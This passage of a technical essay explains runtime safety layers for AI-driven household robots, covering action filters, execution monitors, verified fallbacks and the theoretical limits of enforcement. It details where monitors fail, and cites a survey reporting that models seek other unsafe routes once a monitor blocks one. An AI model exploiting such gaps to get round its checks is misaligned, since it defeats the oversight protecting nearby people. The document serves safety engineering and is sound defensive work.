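| AEGIS, fixed obstacles (Hu and colleagues) | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| AEGIS, fixed obstacles (Agarwal's rerun) | 83.4% | 30.8% | 60.0% | 64.9% |
| Five ellipsoids, fixed obstacles (Agarwal) | 83.4% | 27.0% | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| Five ellipsoids, six motion conditions (Agarwal) | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
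| Five ellipsoids, physical arm (Agarwal) | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

The rerun matters because it comes from outside the original group and gives almost the same collision rates. The physical trial is small, and a person carried the obstacle by hand, so conditions varied from run to run. Even so, chance alone would rarely produce a drop from eleven contacts to three, though it could easily produce the drop from thirteen completed tasks to eleven.

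A safety filter can raise the average completion rate because, in the simulated scenes, the unfiltered arm often knocks the obstacle over, and the obstacle then hides the target or gets in the way. On the longest tasks, however, completion fell from 54.3% to 46.3% under AEGIS. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in training, such as unusually high ones, and that the model may then behave erratically. In Agarwal's tests with fixed obstacles, the share of episodes in which the arm avoided the obstacle but failed at the task rose from 1.5% without a filter to 21.9% with the five ellipsoids. The model outputs ten commands at a time and can't take corrections into account until the next batch. Hu and colleagues propose training data that cover the unusual positions, and Agarwal proposes feeding the corrections back to the model.

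### Why the filtered arm still collides

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never touch the obstacle if the system has picked the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose both object and gripper, yet the collision rate was 27%. Their software can break the second condition, because it removes stray measurements by discarding the fifth of the points farthest from the object's centre, which can include the spout of a teapot. They list this among the causes of the remaining collisions, together with wrongly named and wrongly located obstacles. They attribute the collisions more to perception than to the control method, and note that parts of the arm outside the gripper's ellipsoid also collide.

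Agarwal's results suggest a smaller role for perception. A version of the filter that guarded only the gripper collided in 31.3% of episodes with fixed obstacles, and still collided in 21.9% when given the obstacle's exact shape and position. With all five ellipsoids, exact information reduced the rate from 25.2% to 14.4%. Many of the collisions must therefore have other causes. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoid. The filter predicts how the wrist and forearm will follow a command for the gripper, but the arm's controller does not always move them that way. Commands are also sent only 20 times a second. For moving obstacles, the barrier condition leaves out the obstacle's speed, the term that lowered the gripper's allowed speed by half a metre per second in the example with the hand.

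The strict definition of a collision also raises the collision rate. In the six motion conditions with the filter on, the simulator recorded contact between robot and obstacle in only about half of the episodes counted as collisions. If only these contacts count, the rate fell from 53.9% without the filter to 13.2% with it. In the other episodes counted as collisions, something else must have disturbed the obstacle, possibly the object in the gripper. In AEGIS the gripper's ellipsoid stays the same size when the gripper picks something up, so a long-handled pan would stick out of the protected volume. An engineer could enlarge the ellipsoid after each grasp, but this would cause more refusals in tight spaces.

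Agarwal deliberately shifted the ellipsoid to measure how position errors affect the filter. The filter kept 92% of its benefit with an error of 2.5 centimetres and 73% with an error of 5 centimetres. When the obstacle moved 5 centimetres away and the ellipsoid stayed in place, only 28% remained. The typical error was about 2 centimetres for a fixed obstacle and close to 5 for a moving one. Adding the largest possible error to the margin, as in the stopping-distance test, would work here too. Agarwal lists this as a future extension, along with a term for the obstacle's speed. But a 5-centimetre margin on every side of a drinking glass more than doubles the width the arm has to avoid, which may leave no way through on a crowded counter.

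The filter's behaviour when its constraints conflict is more troubling than any of the rates. If the optimisation has no solution, Agarwal's implementation logs the failure and executes the model's original command, so the filter stops correcting commands when the arm has the least room to move. This is a reasonable shortcut for a benchmark with milk cartons, and the paper discloses it and presents the reduction in collisions as an empirical result, not a guarantee. Near people, the filter would have to stop the arm or make it retreat instead, which requires a verified fallback.

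One small piece of evidence bears on whether protection depends on the proposer. Agarwal ran π0.5 in a faster, less exact configuration behind the same filter, with obstacles that moved 30 centimetres away. The collision rate hardly changed, at 22.9% against 22.4%, while task completion fell by about four percentage points. One would expect this pattern from a central check, but the result comes from two settings of one model. Testing a filter with several unrelated models, as Cardenas and colleagues did for speed limits, would provide much stronger evidence.

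The filters could most easily lose their independence in the choice of obstacle. Both protect one object per episode, which a separate model picks from the instruction and the image. In six of 624 episodes with one set of obstacles, Agarwal's system protected the wrong object because that model had given a plausible but mistaken name. In the kitchen, a filter that protects only the kettle does nothing for the hand beside it, so the filter would need to protect people at all times, whatever object the model names. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) instead guides the filter with the attention of the vision-language-action model itself, a record of which parts of the image influence its output. This removes the need for a separate model, but if a supplier's model gave the hand no attention, the filter could leave the hand unprotected too.

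## Watching the action while it runs, and what happens after a stop

The kitchen robot's enforcement layer approves a ten-second grasp while nobody is near the counter. Four seconds later, somebody reaches across the counter for the salt. The approval was correct when the layer gave it, but it no longer matches the conditions in the room.

Programmers know this as the gap between *time of check* and *time of use*. For example, a program checks whether it may open a file, and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it. The usual fix is to combine the check and the use into one step that nothing can interrupt. A robot can't do that with a ten-second movement, so the enforcement layer has to keep checking while the arm moves.

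A filter on motor commands already checks distances and speeds while the action runs, but it doesn't detect that a skill has failed at the same grasp six times or that the gripper has closed on nothing. The execution monitor detects such failures, as well as changes in the room.

### What the monitor receives and how it can respond

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, by Qin and colleagues, the monitor receives sensor readings, controller states, the motion path, elapsed time and a retry count. It compares these with thresholds and with the skill's expected result. The table uses the paper's pairing of events and responses, but its thresholds are examples that the kitchen robot's owner might choose.

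| Event | Possible threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody enters the workspace | Closer than one metre | Pause, and resume when the space is clear |
| The skill keeps retrying | More than three failed grasps | Ask the owner |
| The expected result is missing | Gripper closed, but no glass in it | Start a recovery skill |
| The robot or its load becomes unstable | Glass slipping in the gripper | Roll back to an earlier safe state |

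The monitor can also end the task or hand control to a person. A pause preserves the task's state, but a stop ends the task and the agent has to plan again.

Rolling back is harder on a robot than on a computer, because the robot has to undo a physical change by moving. In a sample manifest from Qin and colleagues, the rollback for a grasping skill is "release_and_retract". That works if the arm is gripping a glass that still stands on the counter, but it would drop the glass once the arm has lifted it. A manifest would therefore need a different rollback for each stage of the skill. In their simulations, rollback succeeded in only 53% of cases, partly because some skills, such as inspecting an area, have nothing to reverse.

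### Repeated looks and blind spots

A monitor gets many chances to notice the same problem. If each look has a probability s of detecting a hand near the gripper, and the looks are independent, the chance of detecting it within k looks is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

With s = 0.6, the chance that at least one of three independent looks detects the problem is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. At ten looks a second, three looks take up to 0.3 seconds, during which a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels up to 60 centimetres.

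Qin and colleagues use this formula for violations that last through several looks, but real looks are often not independent. Suppose a camera always sees a hand that comes from the left and never sees one that comes from behind an open cupboard door. If 60% of hands come from the left and the rest from behind the door, the camera detects 60% of hands however many times it looks, and only a sensor in another place would raise that rate.

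Rules can also cause a monitor to miss hazards. In the simulations, the monitor ignored people nearby unless the profile for shared spaces was active, which is one reason it caught only about a quarter of intrusions by people. Checking more often won't protect them while the wrong profile is active.

False alarms also accumulate. If each look has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a ten-second grasp with a hundred looks has a 63% chance of at least one needless interruption. Requiring two detections in any three consecutive looks reduces that chance to less than 3%, but it also lowers the chance of detecting the hand within three looks from 94% to 65%.

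### Intercepting a long-running goal

In ROS 2, a *goal* is a request for a longer task, such as driving across a room. The software that receives a goal can accept or refuse it. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends an existing monitoring tool, ROSMonitoring, to follow such goals from start to finish.

One goal uses five channels. Three carry requests and replies for sending the goal, cancelling it and fetching the result. The other two carry progress reports and status updates. ROSMonitoring generates a relay for each channel, reroutes the messages through these relays and groups the messages by goal ID. For each message, the relay waits for a verdict from a separate program that holds the rules.

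The right way to block a goal depends on whether it has reached the navigation software. If it has not, the monitor withholds the goal and sends back a refusal so that the sender does not wait for a reply that will never come. If the navigation software has accepted the goal, the robot may already be moving. Suppressing a progress report would hide the motion without stopping it, so the monitor also sends a request to cancel.

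A ROS 2 server can reject a cancellation request. On the kitchen robot, the server for "grasp" is part of the supplier's code, so the layer also needs a way to stop the arm without relying on that code.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested three rules on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm and a gripper:

- The robot may start driving only if its arm is folded or in a compact carrying position.
- While it is driving, it must refuse new arm movements.
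- While it is driving, it must refuse to open the gripper.

In the logical notation that RoboGuard uses, the second rule is

G (arm_request → ¬navigation_active).

During a five-metre drive in one scenario, the robot received a request to unfold its arm. Without the monitor, the arm moved during the drive. With it, the arm stayed folded and the robot kept driving. In the other scenario, the robot was carrying a box and received a request to open the gripper after two metres. It dropped the box without the monitor and held on to it with the monitor running. The navigation and arm software are separate packages, and neither tracks what the other is doing, which is the same problem the kitchen robot's owner has with two suppliers. The monitor enforced these rules without changes to either package.

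The tests don't show the monitor interrupting a motion, which is the hardest part of its job, because both refusals came before the forbidden movement began. Paltrinieri and Ferrando plan to test cancellation later. In these tests, they also never asked the robot to start driving with its arm in a forbidden position.

The rules, as printed, have their own gap between check and use. Suppose the arm software has accepted a request to unfold, but the arm has not yet moved. If a request to drive arrives at that moment, the monitor detects a folded arm and the drive begins, but the arm then unfolds on the way. A fourth rule could close this gap by blocking new drives while an arm movement is active. Paltrinieri and Ferrando point out a related case, in which the grasp has finished but the gripper is still holding a fixed handle. Driving off would then be dangerous even though no arm movement is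 active.

The delay test used short goals that computed Fibonacci numbers and a rule program that approved everything. Over 7,600 combinations of settings, the median run took 6.5 times as long with the monitor as without it. In the largest run, 400 goals took 8.8 seconds with the monitor and 0.9 seconds without it. The monitor added about 20 milliseconds per goal, and the ratio is high mainly because each goal took only about 2 milliseconds without it. That delay would hardly matter for a ten-second grasp, although frequent progress reports would add to it.

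The benchmark doesn't measure how long the robot takes to halt after a violation, which matters more for safety. The monitor sends messages to the rule program one at a time over a single connection, so an urgent report may wait behind routine ones. The benchmark never ran two goals at once, so it doesn't show how long that wait could be.

### Testing whether the safety proof still applies

The stopping-distance test is safe for a robot whose brakes work as the model assumes. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a way to check that assumption during operation by turning a verified model into a runtime test. The test checks whether the model could have produced the second of two successive measurements from the first. If it could, the safety proof also covers the new state, as *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains in applying the method to self-driving cars. Otherwise, the proof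 no longer covers the robot, and the fallback takes over.

Mitsch and Platzer use a water tank as their example. The tank holds at most m litres and now contains x. A controller sets the flow f at intervals of at most ε seconds, and the model allows it to drain up to one litre per second or to fill no faster than would bring the tank to the brim by the next decision. If the level is x⁺ after t seconds, the test is

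−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + ft, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t ≤ ε.

Each condition comes from a part of the model. The controller must have chosen a permitted flow, the level must have changed by the amount that flow would produce, no level may be negative, and the controller must have run on time. A theorem prover derives these conditions from the model step by step, which prevents mistakes that are easy to make by hand, such as checking a limit only at the end of the interval. A real monitor needs some tolerance when it checks the change in level, because no measured level will match the prediction exactly.

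It would be simpler to check only that x stays below m. But when that check fails, the tank has already overflowed.

The method would detect weak brakes on the kitchen robot. The robot is moving at 1 metre per second and should slow by 2 metres per second every second, so after a tenth of a second of braking it should be moving at 0.8 metres per second. If it is still moving at 0.9, its brakes have half their assumed strength, and it needs another 40 centimetres to stop instead of 16. The robot is already braking as hard as it can when the monitor finds the fault.

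For this reason, Mitsch and Platzer add a *prediction monitor*, which checks before each interval whether a deviation of a stated size could lead to harm. If that check passed, the system is still safe when the model test fails. The deviation must be limited because no test can protect a machine that might depart from its model by any amount. Repeated failures are also a reason to correct the model. If the robot brakes weakly in an empty kitchen in the morning, the layer can lower its maximum speed before anyone comes to lunch.

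The same test can detect a person who moves faster than the model allows. If the model assumes a top speed of 1.6 metres per second, a person can move at most 16 centimetres in a tenth of a second, or 26 centimetres as measured if each of the two position measurements can be off by 5 centimetres. A child running at 4 metres per second covers 40 centimetres in that time, so the movement fails the test and the robot brakes, though perhaps too late. Other parts of the model, such as the grip of the floor, are hard to measure. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state.

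### The simple controller that takes over

When a check fails, something other than the skill has to control the motors. In the Simplex architecture, the verified backup, which is deliberately simple, takes over. According to Crenshaw (2008), Lui Sha described this approach in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the principle with sorting. Engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They allow the fast program only to reorder the list, not to add, change or delete items, and then check in one pass whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the user always gets a correct result.

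A robot often has no equivalent test for whether a command is correct. It is enough to check that the simple controller could still recover after the command. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and to accept every other command without proof that it is correct.

The switch must happen while the simple controller can still succeed, even from the worst state the robot could reach before the next check. For the kitchen robot driving at 1 metre per second towards a fixed obstacle, with checks every tenth of a second, the stopping-distance test set this point at 41 centimetres if the skill commands acceleration. Switching later could cause a collision, and switching earlier would take control from the skill while it could still safely continue.

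Switching back is safe as soon as a command from the skill passes the check again. But the skill will often repeat the request that caused the switch, and the robot would then jerk as control moves back and forth between the two controllers. A designer can prevent this by requiring a larger safety margin before switching back, for example 60 centimetres of clear space for one second. If the skill's code has crashed, it should also have to restart and pass a self-test before it regains control.

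After a longer pause, the original approval is out of date because somebody may have taken the glass or put a hot pan beside it. The layer should treat the rest of the task as a new request, with a new camera image and new permission and physical checks.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real-world example. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

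Simplex protects against faulty software, but its simple controller relies on a model of the machine. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the machine moves, so a fallback designed for the undamaged machine may no longer work. A seized wheel on the kitchen robot, for example, could make it swerve under braking. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), engineers use ModelPlex monitors the same way as Simplex monitors, but ModelPlex also checks how the machine and its surroundings behave. ModelPlex could detect the change caused by the seized wheel, but the robot would still need a fallback that tolerates it.

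### Cutting power and stopping under control

Machine builders distinguish three kinds of stop, categories 0, 1 and 2 in the standard IEC 60204-1. The choice between them matters when the kitchen robot is carrying a pan of hot soup.

| Category | What happens to the motors | Effect on the arm and the pan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They lose power at once | The joint brakes clamp abruptly, and the soup may spill. Some grippers open without power |
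| 1 | They slow the robot, then lose power | The pan comes to rest level. The gripper must hold it without power |
| 2 | They slow the robot and keep their power | The pan stays level and the gripper stays closed, as long as the motors and their controllers work |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power can start moving again if a fault occurs. A controlled stop relies on the motor controllers to slow the robot, so safety controllers often supervise the slowdown and cut the power if it takes too long.

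### When stopping is dangerous

The proof in the previous section assumed that the robot could always brake at full strength, which is no longer true when it is carrying soup. When a pan slows by 2 metres per second every second, the surface of the soup tilts by about 11 degrees. In a pan 28 centimetres wide, the soup rises nearly 3 centimetres at the front edge, and sloshing can take it higher. Braking hard as a fallback could therefore protect somebody from a collision but scald them with spilled soup.

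The designer could limit braking to 0.5 metres per second every second, which keeps the rise below 1 centimetre. The robot would then need 1 metre to stop from 1 metre per second, instead of 25 centimetres. It would have to carry the pan at about 0.3 metres per second, from which it can stop gently within 9 centimetres. The load changes both the fallback and the safe set, so the layer needs reliable information about what is in the gripper.

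Even a perfectly controlled stop may leave the pan above somebody's lap. The robot then has to put it down, and this movement needs its own checks. A fallback can therefore have several stages, such as holding still, waiting for people to move back, and then placing the pan on the stove.

A category 0 stop is not safe for a standing humanoid robot, because the robot needs its motors to stay balanced and falls when they lose power. When a rigid pole 1.3 metres tall, about the height of the Unitree G1, tips over, its top hits the floor at roughly 6 metres per second. A real robot usually buckles at the knees and falls less hard, but the G1 weighs about 35 kilograms and could land on a child. A better fallback is for the robot to take a step to regain balance, then crouch or sit before the power goes off. This requires working motors, sensors and balance software, and a fault might have disabled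 any of them.

A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed that the movement after a stop can be worse than the stop. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. According to the suspension order that California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued later that month, it then tried to pull over while she was underneath it. It travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7 miles per hour before stopping again.

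Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and explained the cause in its report to the US road safety regulator. The software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so it commanded the car to pull over out of the traffic lane instead of staying where it was. Cruise changed the software so that the car would remain stationary in such a case.

Pulling over is often a sensible fallback, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Here, both the estimate and the fallback premise in the induction over control cycles failed. The software's estimate of the collision left out the person under the car, and pulling over was safe only if nobody was there. After any contact, a robot should have positive evidence of clear space before it moves again. Failing to detect people is weak evidence of clear space when the impact may have put somebody where the sensors cannot see them.

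A robot that stays still can also injure somebody. If the kitchen arm has pinned a hand against the counter, a stop that locks its joints keeps the hand trapped. ISO 10218 therefore requires industrial robots to let people move the arm without drive power. With a household robot, a frightened person needs to be able to do this without reading the manual.

### When the layer itself fails

If the enforcement layer crashes, the robot can either carry out every command unchecked or refuse them all. The first choice makes sense for some aircraft systems, such as automatic ground-collision avoidance, because a trained pilot is still flying if the system switches itself off after a fault. On the kitchen robot, that choice would leave an unverified skill controlling the robot. Qin and colleagues choose refusal as the default, but a walking humanoid that refuses every command also refuses the ones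 that keep it upright. It therefore needs a separate controller to carry out a fallback. That controller could use the last checked plan, which the design of Mehmood and colleagues stores.

Engineers commonly detect the crash with a *watchdog timer*, a separate counter that runs down unless the layer resets it at regular intervals. If the counter reaches zero, it triggers the fallback. The timeout adds to the reaction time in the stopping-distance test. During a timeout of a tenth of a second, a robot moving at 1 metre per second and a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second get another 26 centimetres closer.

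A watchdog can detect that the checking layer has stopped resetting its timer, but not that the layer is making wrong decisions. A layer that approves everything because of a bug may still reset the timer on schedule. The watchdog can also miss a freeze in the checks if another part of the program keeps resetting the timer. A better design lets the layer reset the timer only after a complete cycle of checks. It can also insert a test command that breaks a rule, on a path disconnected from the motors, and require the layer to refuse it. Recovery attempts also need a limit because, as Qin and colleagues note, a badly written recovery routine can retry forever.

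Engineers run several copies of the layer and compare the results to catch wrong answers. With two copies, any disagreement triggers the fallback, so the robot is safer but stops more often. With three, the robot can follow the majority and keep working after one copy fails, which suits a humanoid that needs continuous control.

The benefit depends on whether the copies fail independently. Suppose each copy has a one in a thousand chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two of three fail that day is about three in a million. But if one failure in twenty comes from a bug that all three share, the chance that all fail together is fifty in a million. Copies of the same program share all its bugs, so different teams may have to write the copies, or a simpler method may have to do the second check.

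Copies can also share a power supply, a processor or a camera. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller and that the simple controller always runs on time. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* cites a stricter Canadian rule that a nuclear power plant's safety systems must be completely separate from its control systems and isolated from each other as far as possible. Under a rule like that, the kitchen robot's fallback controller would need its own processor, battery and sensors for detecting people.

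## What no filter on actions can enforce

Even with perfect sensors, hardware that never failed and a fallback that always worked, the kitchen robot's enforcement layer couldn't enforce every rule the owner might want. Some rules require things that no check on proposed actions can bring about or detect, and computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely which rules these are.

### Safety and liveness

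Every evening, the kitchen robot has to bring the owner a cup of liquid medicine. The owner sets two rules: the robot must not spill the medicine, and must deliver it.

The rule against spilling is a *safety property*, which means that every violation shows at a definite moment and nothing afterwards can repair it. If the medicine hits the floor at 7:42, the robot has broken the rule, whatever it does next. Call everything that happens in one evening a run. Then a rule is a safety property if

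every run that violates it has a finite beginning whose every continuation also violates it.

The rule about delivery is a *liveness property*. Something good must eventually happen, and at no moment is it too late. If the robot has stood in the hall for three hours, it may still deliver the medicine in the fourth, and after a spill it could fetch another dose. A rule is a liveness property if

every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies it.

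The terms "safety" and "liveness" describe the form of a rule, not how dangerous it is to break. "Never play music after ten" is a safety property, while a robot that never brings heart medicine violates only a liveness property, even though its owner could die.

### Why a monitor that halts can enforce only safety properties

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and halt the program when it is about to break a rule. It proves that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, because any rule it can enforce under three limits fits the definition of a safety property. First, the monitor watches one run, so its decision can depend only on that run. Second, it has no access to future steps and the run could end at any moment, so it must reject a beginning that breaks the rule even if a later step would have corrected the violation.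 Third, if it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite time.

Suppose a robot must deliver medicine to its owner. The medicine is undelivered when the robot sets off, so a monitor that treated this as a violation would halt the robot at the start, and the owner would never get the medicine. A monitor that waited until delivery became impossible would never intervene, because that moment would never come. Halting the robot wouldn't help in any case, because it would prevent the delivery.

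The owner can get closer with a rule like one of Schneider's examples, in which a seller who has taken payment may do nothing except provide the service. Here, once the robot has picked up the medicine, it may do nothing except deliver it. The layer can enforce this rule by blocking every other task, but the robot can still obey it by standing in the hall with the cup, without ever delivering the medicine.

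Many enforcement layers also modify actions, for example by slowing the arm. This makes them more useful but does not let them enforce more rules. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves this limit for layers that allow, block or replace an agent's action before it takes effect. Such a layer can enforce a safety property if its memory can track whether the run so far complies and the facts it receives are correct.

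A filter can still make success more likely. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that blocking some actions raised agents' task completion rate on one benchmark, because those actions would have done damage the agents could not recover from. In the kitchen, a filter that stops the agent from spilling the last dose keeps delivery possible. But if the agent never asks to drive to the owner, the filter cannot make it deliver the dose.

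### Holding actions back and adding new ones

Schneider's monitor cannot postpone a decision. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, gave the monitor two more powers. Their *edit automaton* can hold back an action while the program continues as if the action had succeeded, and it can insert actions of its own.

The rule that a program must eventually confirm every payment it makes isn't a safety property, because an unconfirmed payment can always be confirmed later. An edit automaton enforces the rule by holding each payment until the program sends the confirmation, then releasing both. If the confirmation never comes, the payment never goes out. Ray uses the same example to show the problem with a layer that must decide immediately. Such a layer can't take the money back if it allows a payment and no confirmation comes, but blocking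 the payment would also stop programs that were about to confirm.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce *renewal properties*, provided that the monitor can compute whether a finite run complies and that doing nothing complies. In an endless run that obeys a renewal property, the rule is satisfied again and again, and each time the monitor can release the actions it has held. Some liveness properties are renewal properties, but not all. Suppose a robot must eventually close every cupboard it opens, and it always opens the next cupboard before closing the previous one. Every cupboard eventually gets closed, but after the first is opened there is always at least one open, so the monitor would hold the actions back forever.

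On a robot, the main difficulty is that holding back a physical action has visible effects. Suppose the robot must close the medicine cabinet every time it opens it. An edit automaton would hold the command to open the door until the agent sent the command to close it. But the robot has to take the medicine out in between, and it can't do that while the door is still closed. Ligatti and colleagues note the same problem with email, where a monitor can't hold back a message until the reply arrives, because there will be no reply until the message is sent. They also point out that some actions have a different effect when they happen later. A robot reaching for a glass may close its hand on somebody's fingers if the monitor releases the grasp command three seconds late.

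The layer can hold back a plan more easily than a movement. For example, it could refuse any plan that opens the cabinet without a later step to close it. But this rule applies only to what the plan contains, and the robot may still drop the medicine, start cleaning it up and never close the cabinet.

The layer could insert actions to close the cabinet itself, but it would need to find the door, plan a path for the arm and handle a jammed hinge. To guarantee delivery the same way, it would have to navigate, grasp the cup and hand it over. It would then be a second agent, far too large to inspect line by line, and it could also fail at the task.

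Undoing an action is no substitute for preventing it. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) distinguishes *enforcement*, which counters incorrect behaviour before it happens, from *adaptation*, in which a monitor may let a violation occur and then tries to limit its effects. A robot that mops up spilled hot soup is adapting, and it may get the floor as clean as before, but it can't undo a burn the soup has caused.

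### Events that the layer can only observe

The layer can't stop time from passing or people from moving, so even some safety properties are unenforceable. If the owner wants the medicine by eight o'clock, delivery becomes a safety property, because a failure can be detected at exactly eight. But the layer can't stop the clock at 7:59 to prevent that failure. Schneider noticed this exception, and Basin, Jugé and colleagues turned it into an exact condition for enforceability in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012).

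An event is *controllable* if the monitor can prevent it and *observable* if the monitor can only detect it. A rule is enforceable if and only if every violation becomes final at a controllable event, the monitor can compute whether the run so far can still comply, and a run in which nothing has happened yet complies.

They illustrate this with two rules about a computer system. The first forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or stop the clock, but it can enforce the rule by refusing logins. The second requires the system to deliver a result within three time units of a request. The system violates this rule when the clock ticks past the deadline, which the monitor can't prevent, so it can only record the violation.

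In the kitchen, the layer can enforce the rule "After touching somebody, the arm may not start another task for ten seconds", because it controls when a task starts. It cannot enforce "Nobody may ever be within ten centimetres of the arm", because somebody can walk up to the arm while it is standing still.

A filter on actions cannot enforce the owner's speed rule either, because a person can break it by stepping within a metre of a robot that is driving fast. An engineer can replace it with a stricter rule that only the robot's own commands can break. Under this rule, the robot may drive at a given speed only if it could slow to 0.25 metres per second before anyone got within a metre. With the brakes and walking speed used earlier, slowing from 1 metre per second takes 0.475 seconds, including a delay of 0.1 seconds. In that time the robot covers about 33 centimetres and the person 76. So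 the robot may drive at 1 metre per second only while everybody is at least 2.1 metres away.

Like the stopping-distance test, the stricter rule assumes a top speed for people. Basin and colleagues define enforceability relative to a set of possible runs, and every such assumption shrinks that set. If a child rushes into the kitchen, the actual run may fall outside the set.

Basin and colleagues show that a program can decide whether a rule is enforceable if someone writes it as a finite-state automaton, so designers don't have to sort rules by hand. Large rules can require a great deal of computation. The program would identify "medicine by eight" as unenforceable before anyone relied on it.

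A monitor may also have more control over some actions than others. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, distinguish actions that the monitor can block, insert, both block and insert, or only observe. On the kitchen robot, the layer can block a pouring motion but may not know how to perform one. It can insert a pause before a movement, and it can both block and insert a warning beep. It can only observe a person's step. Khoury and Hallé prove that more control over an action never reduces the set of enforceable rules and may enlarge it. A monitor that can only observe can enforce only the rule that nothing can violate.

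### Rules that compare several runs

Suppose the owner doesn't want visitors to know when she is ill. When she is well, the robot comes into the kitchen from the hall. When she is ill, it checks on her first and comes from the bedroom. Both routes are permitted, and a visitor who saw only one would learn nothing, but someone who visits often can work out that the bedroom route means she is ill.

The owner's rule is that what visitors see must not depend on her health. It concerns the relation between runs. For any two runs in which the robot receives the same requests and differs only in what it knows about her health,

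what visitors see in one run = what visitors see in the other.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies rules of this kind for software agents. In its example, a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. If a confidential interview in the calendar changes which free slots the assistant offers, the assistant leaks information, even though every slot it offers is free.

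They prove that a monitor which checks single runs and never raises a false alarm misses every violation of such a rule. A single run always agrees with itself, so no run breaks the rule on its own, and a monitor that flagged any run would be raising a false alarm. Better sensors or a more capable language model in the monitor wouldn't change this. In their tests, nine language models approved the individual steps of a constructed leak almost every time but flagged the leak when they received both runs together. None of the six existing guardrail systems that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs.

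One remedy is a stricter rule that applies to single runs, such as requiring the robot always to come from the hall. Schneider notes that monitors that claim to prevent information leaks enforce stricter rules of this kind. Under the hall rule, the robot makes a detour whenever it has been in the bedroom, and its arrival time may still reveal information about the owner.

Another remedy is to compare plans before the robot moves. An engineer could give the planner each request twice, once with the true information about the owner's health and once with the opposite, and stop the robot from proceeding if the visible parts of the plans differ. This works for a planner that always returns the same plan for the same input. A language model's output is usually somewhat random, so two plans may differ by chance, and one comparison is weak evidence. Suppose the model chooses the hall on 80% of days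 when the owner is well and 50% of days when she is ill. A tester would need roughly forty plans of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

### Permitted steps that add up to a hazard

A tea towel on a cold stove is harmless, and so is a hot burner with nothing on it. If the cleaning module puts the towel on the stove and the food module then switches on the burner, a filter that checks each action separately approves both, and the kitchen may catch fire.

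A filter can prevent this hazard, because "no burner may be on with a towel on it" is a safety property. To enforce it, the filter has to remember what has already happened. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file, which requires a monitor with two states, "no file read" and "file read". In the kitchen, the states are "stove clear" and "towel on stove". In the second state, the filter blocks the command to switch on the burner until the robot has taken the towel away. The filter also has to stop the robot from putting a towel on a burner that is already on.

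Other hazards need a counter. Ray gives the example of a daily limit on payments to each recipient, where the layer allows a payment v only if

spent today + v ≤ limit.

Suppose the owner may have at most four painkillers a day, and the robot brings them on request. A limit of two per request wouldn't protect her, since she could ask six times. A counter would, as long as the layer keeps it and takes the time from a clock that the agent can't set. If the count restarts at midnight, the robot could bring four tablets at 11:50 p.m. and four more at 12:10 a.m. It would be safer to count the tablets handed over in the last 24 hours, though that still misses any the owner takes from the drawer herself.

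Pandey and colleagues have some evidence that checks across several steps work. In their test, a live agent could make disclosures that were each permitted but together exceeded what the user had agreed to. It did so in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether each action served the user's request made no measurable difference, while a guard that took the combination into account eliminated the failures. The main limitation for a home is that they knew which combination to look for. With 200 kinds of action, there are 40,000 ordered pairs and eight million sequences of three, and nobody will review them all. It helps to describe the dangerous state instead of the steps that lead to it. A rule such as "no fabric near a hot burner" also covers a curtain or an oven glove, provided the layer can recognise them.

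*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that runtime monitors improve safety in practice, but their guarantees cover only one step or a few steps, and no current system reliably extends them to whole tasks at scale. The survey also reports that models look for other unsafe routes after a monitor blocks the direct one. A rule against one dangerous sequence may therefore lead the agent to another that the rules don't cover.

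### Two robots and one shelf

The owner buys a second robot, with its own enforcement layer. Each layer lets its robot put up to 15 kilograms on a pantry shelf that can hold 25. Each robot puts a 15-kilogram crate on the shelf, and both layers report full compliance. The shelf collapses under the combined 30 kilograms.

Schneider shows that monitors working together enforce all of their separate rules at once. For the shelf, this gives

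load A ≤ 15 and load B ≤ 15,

which does not imply that load A + load B ≤ 25. No amount of care within either layer closes that gap.

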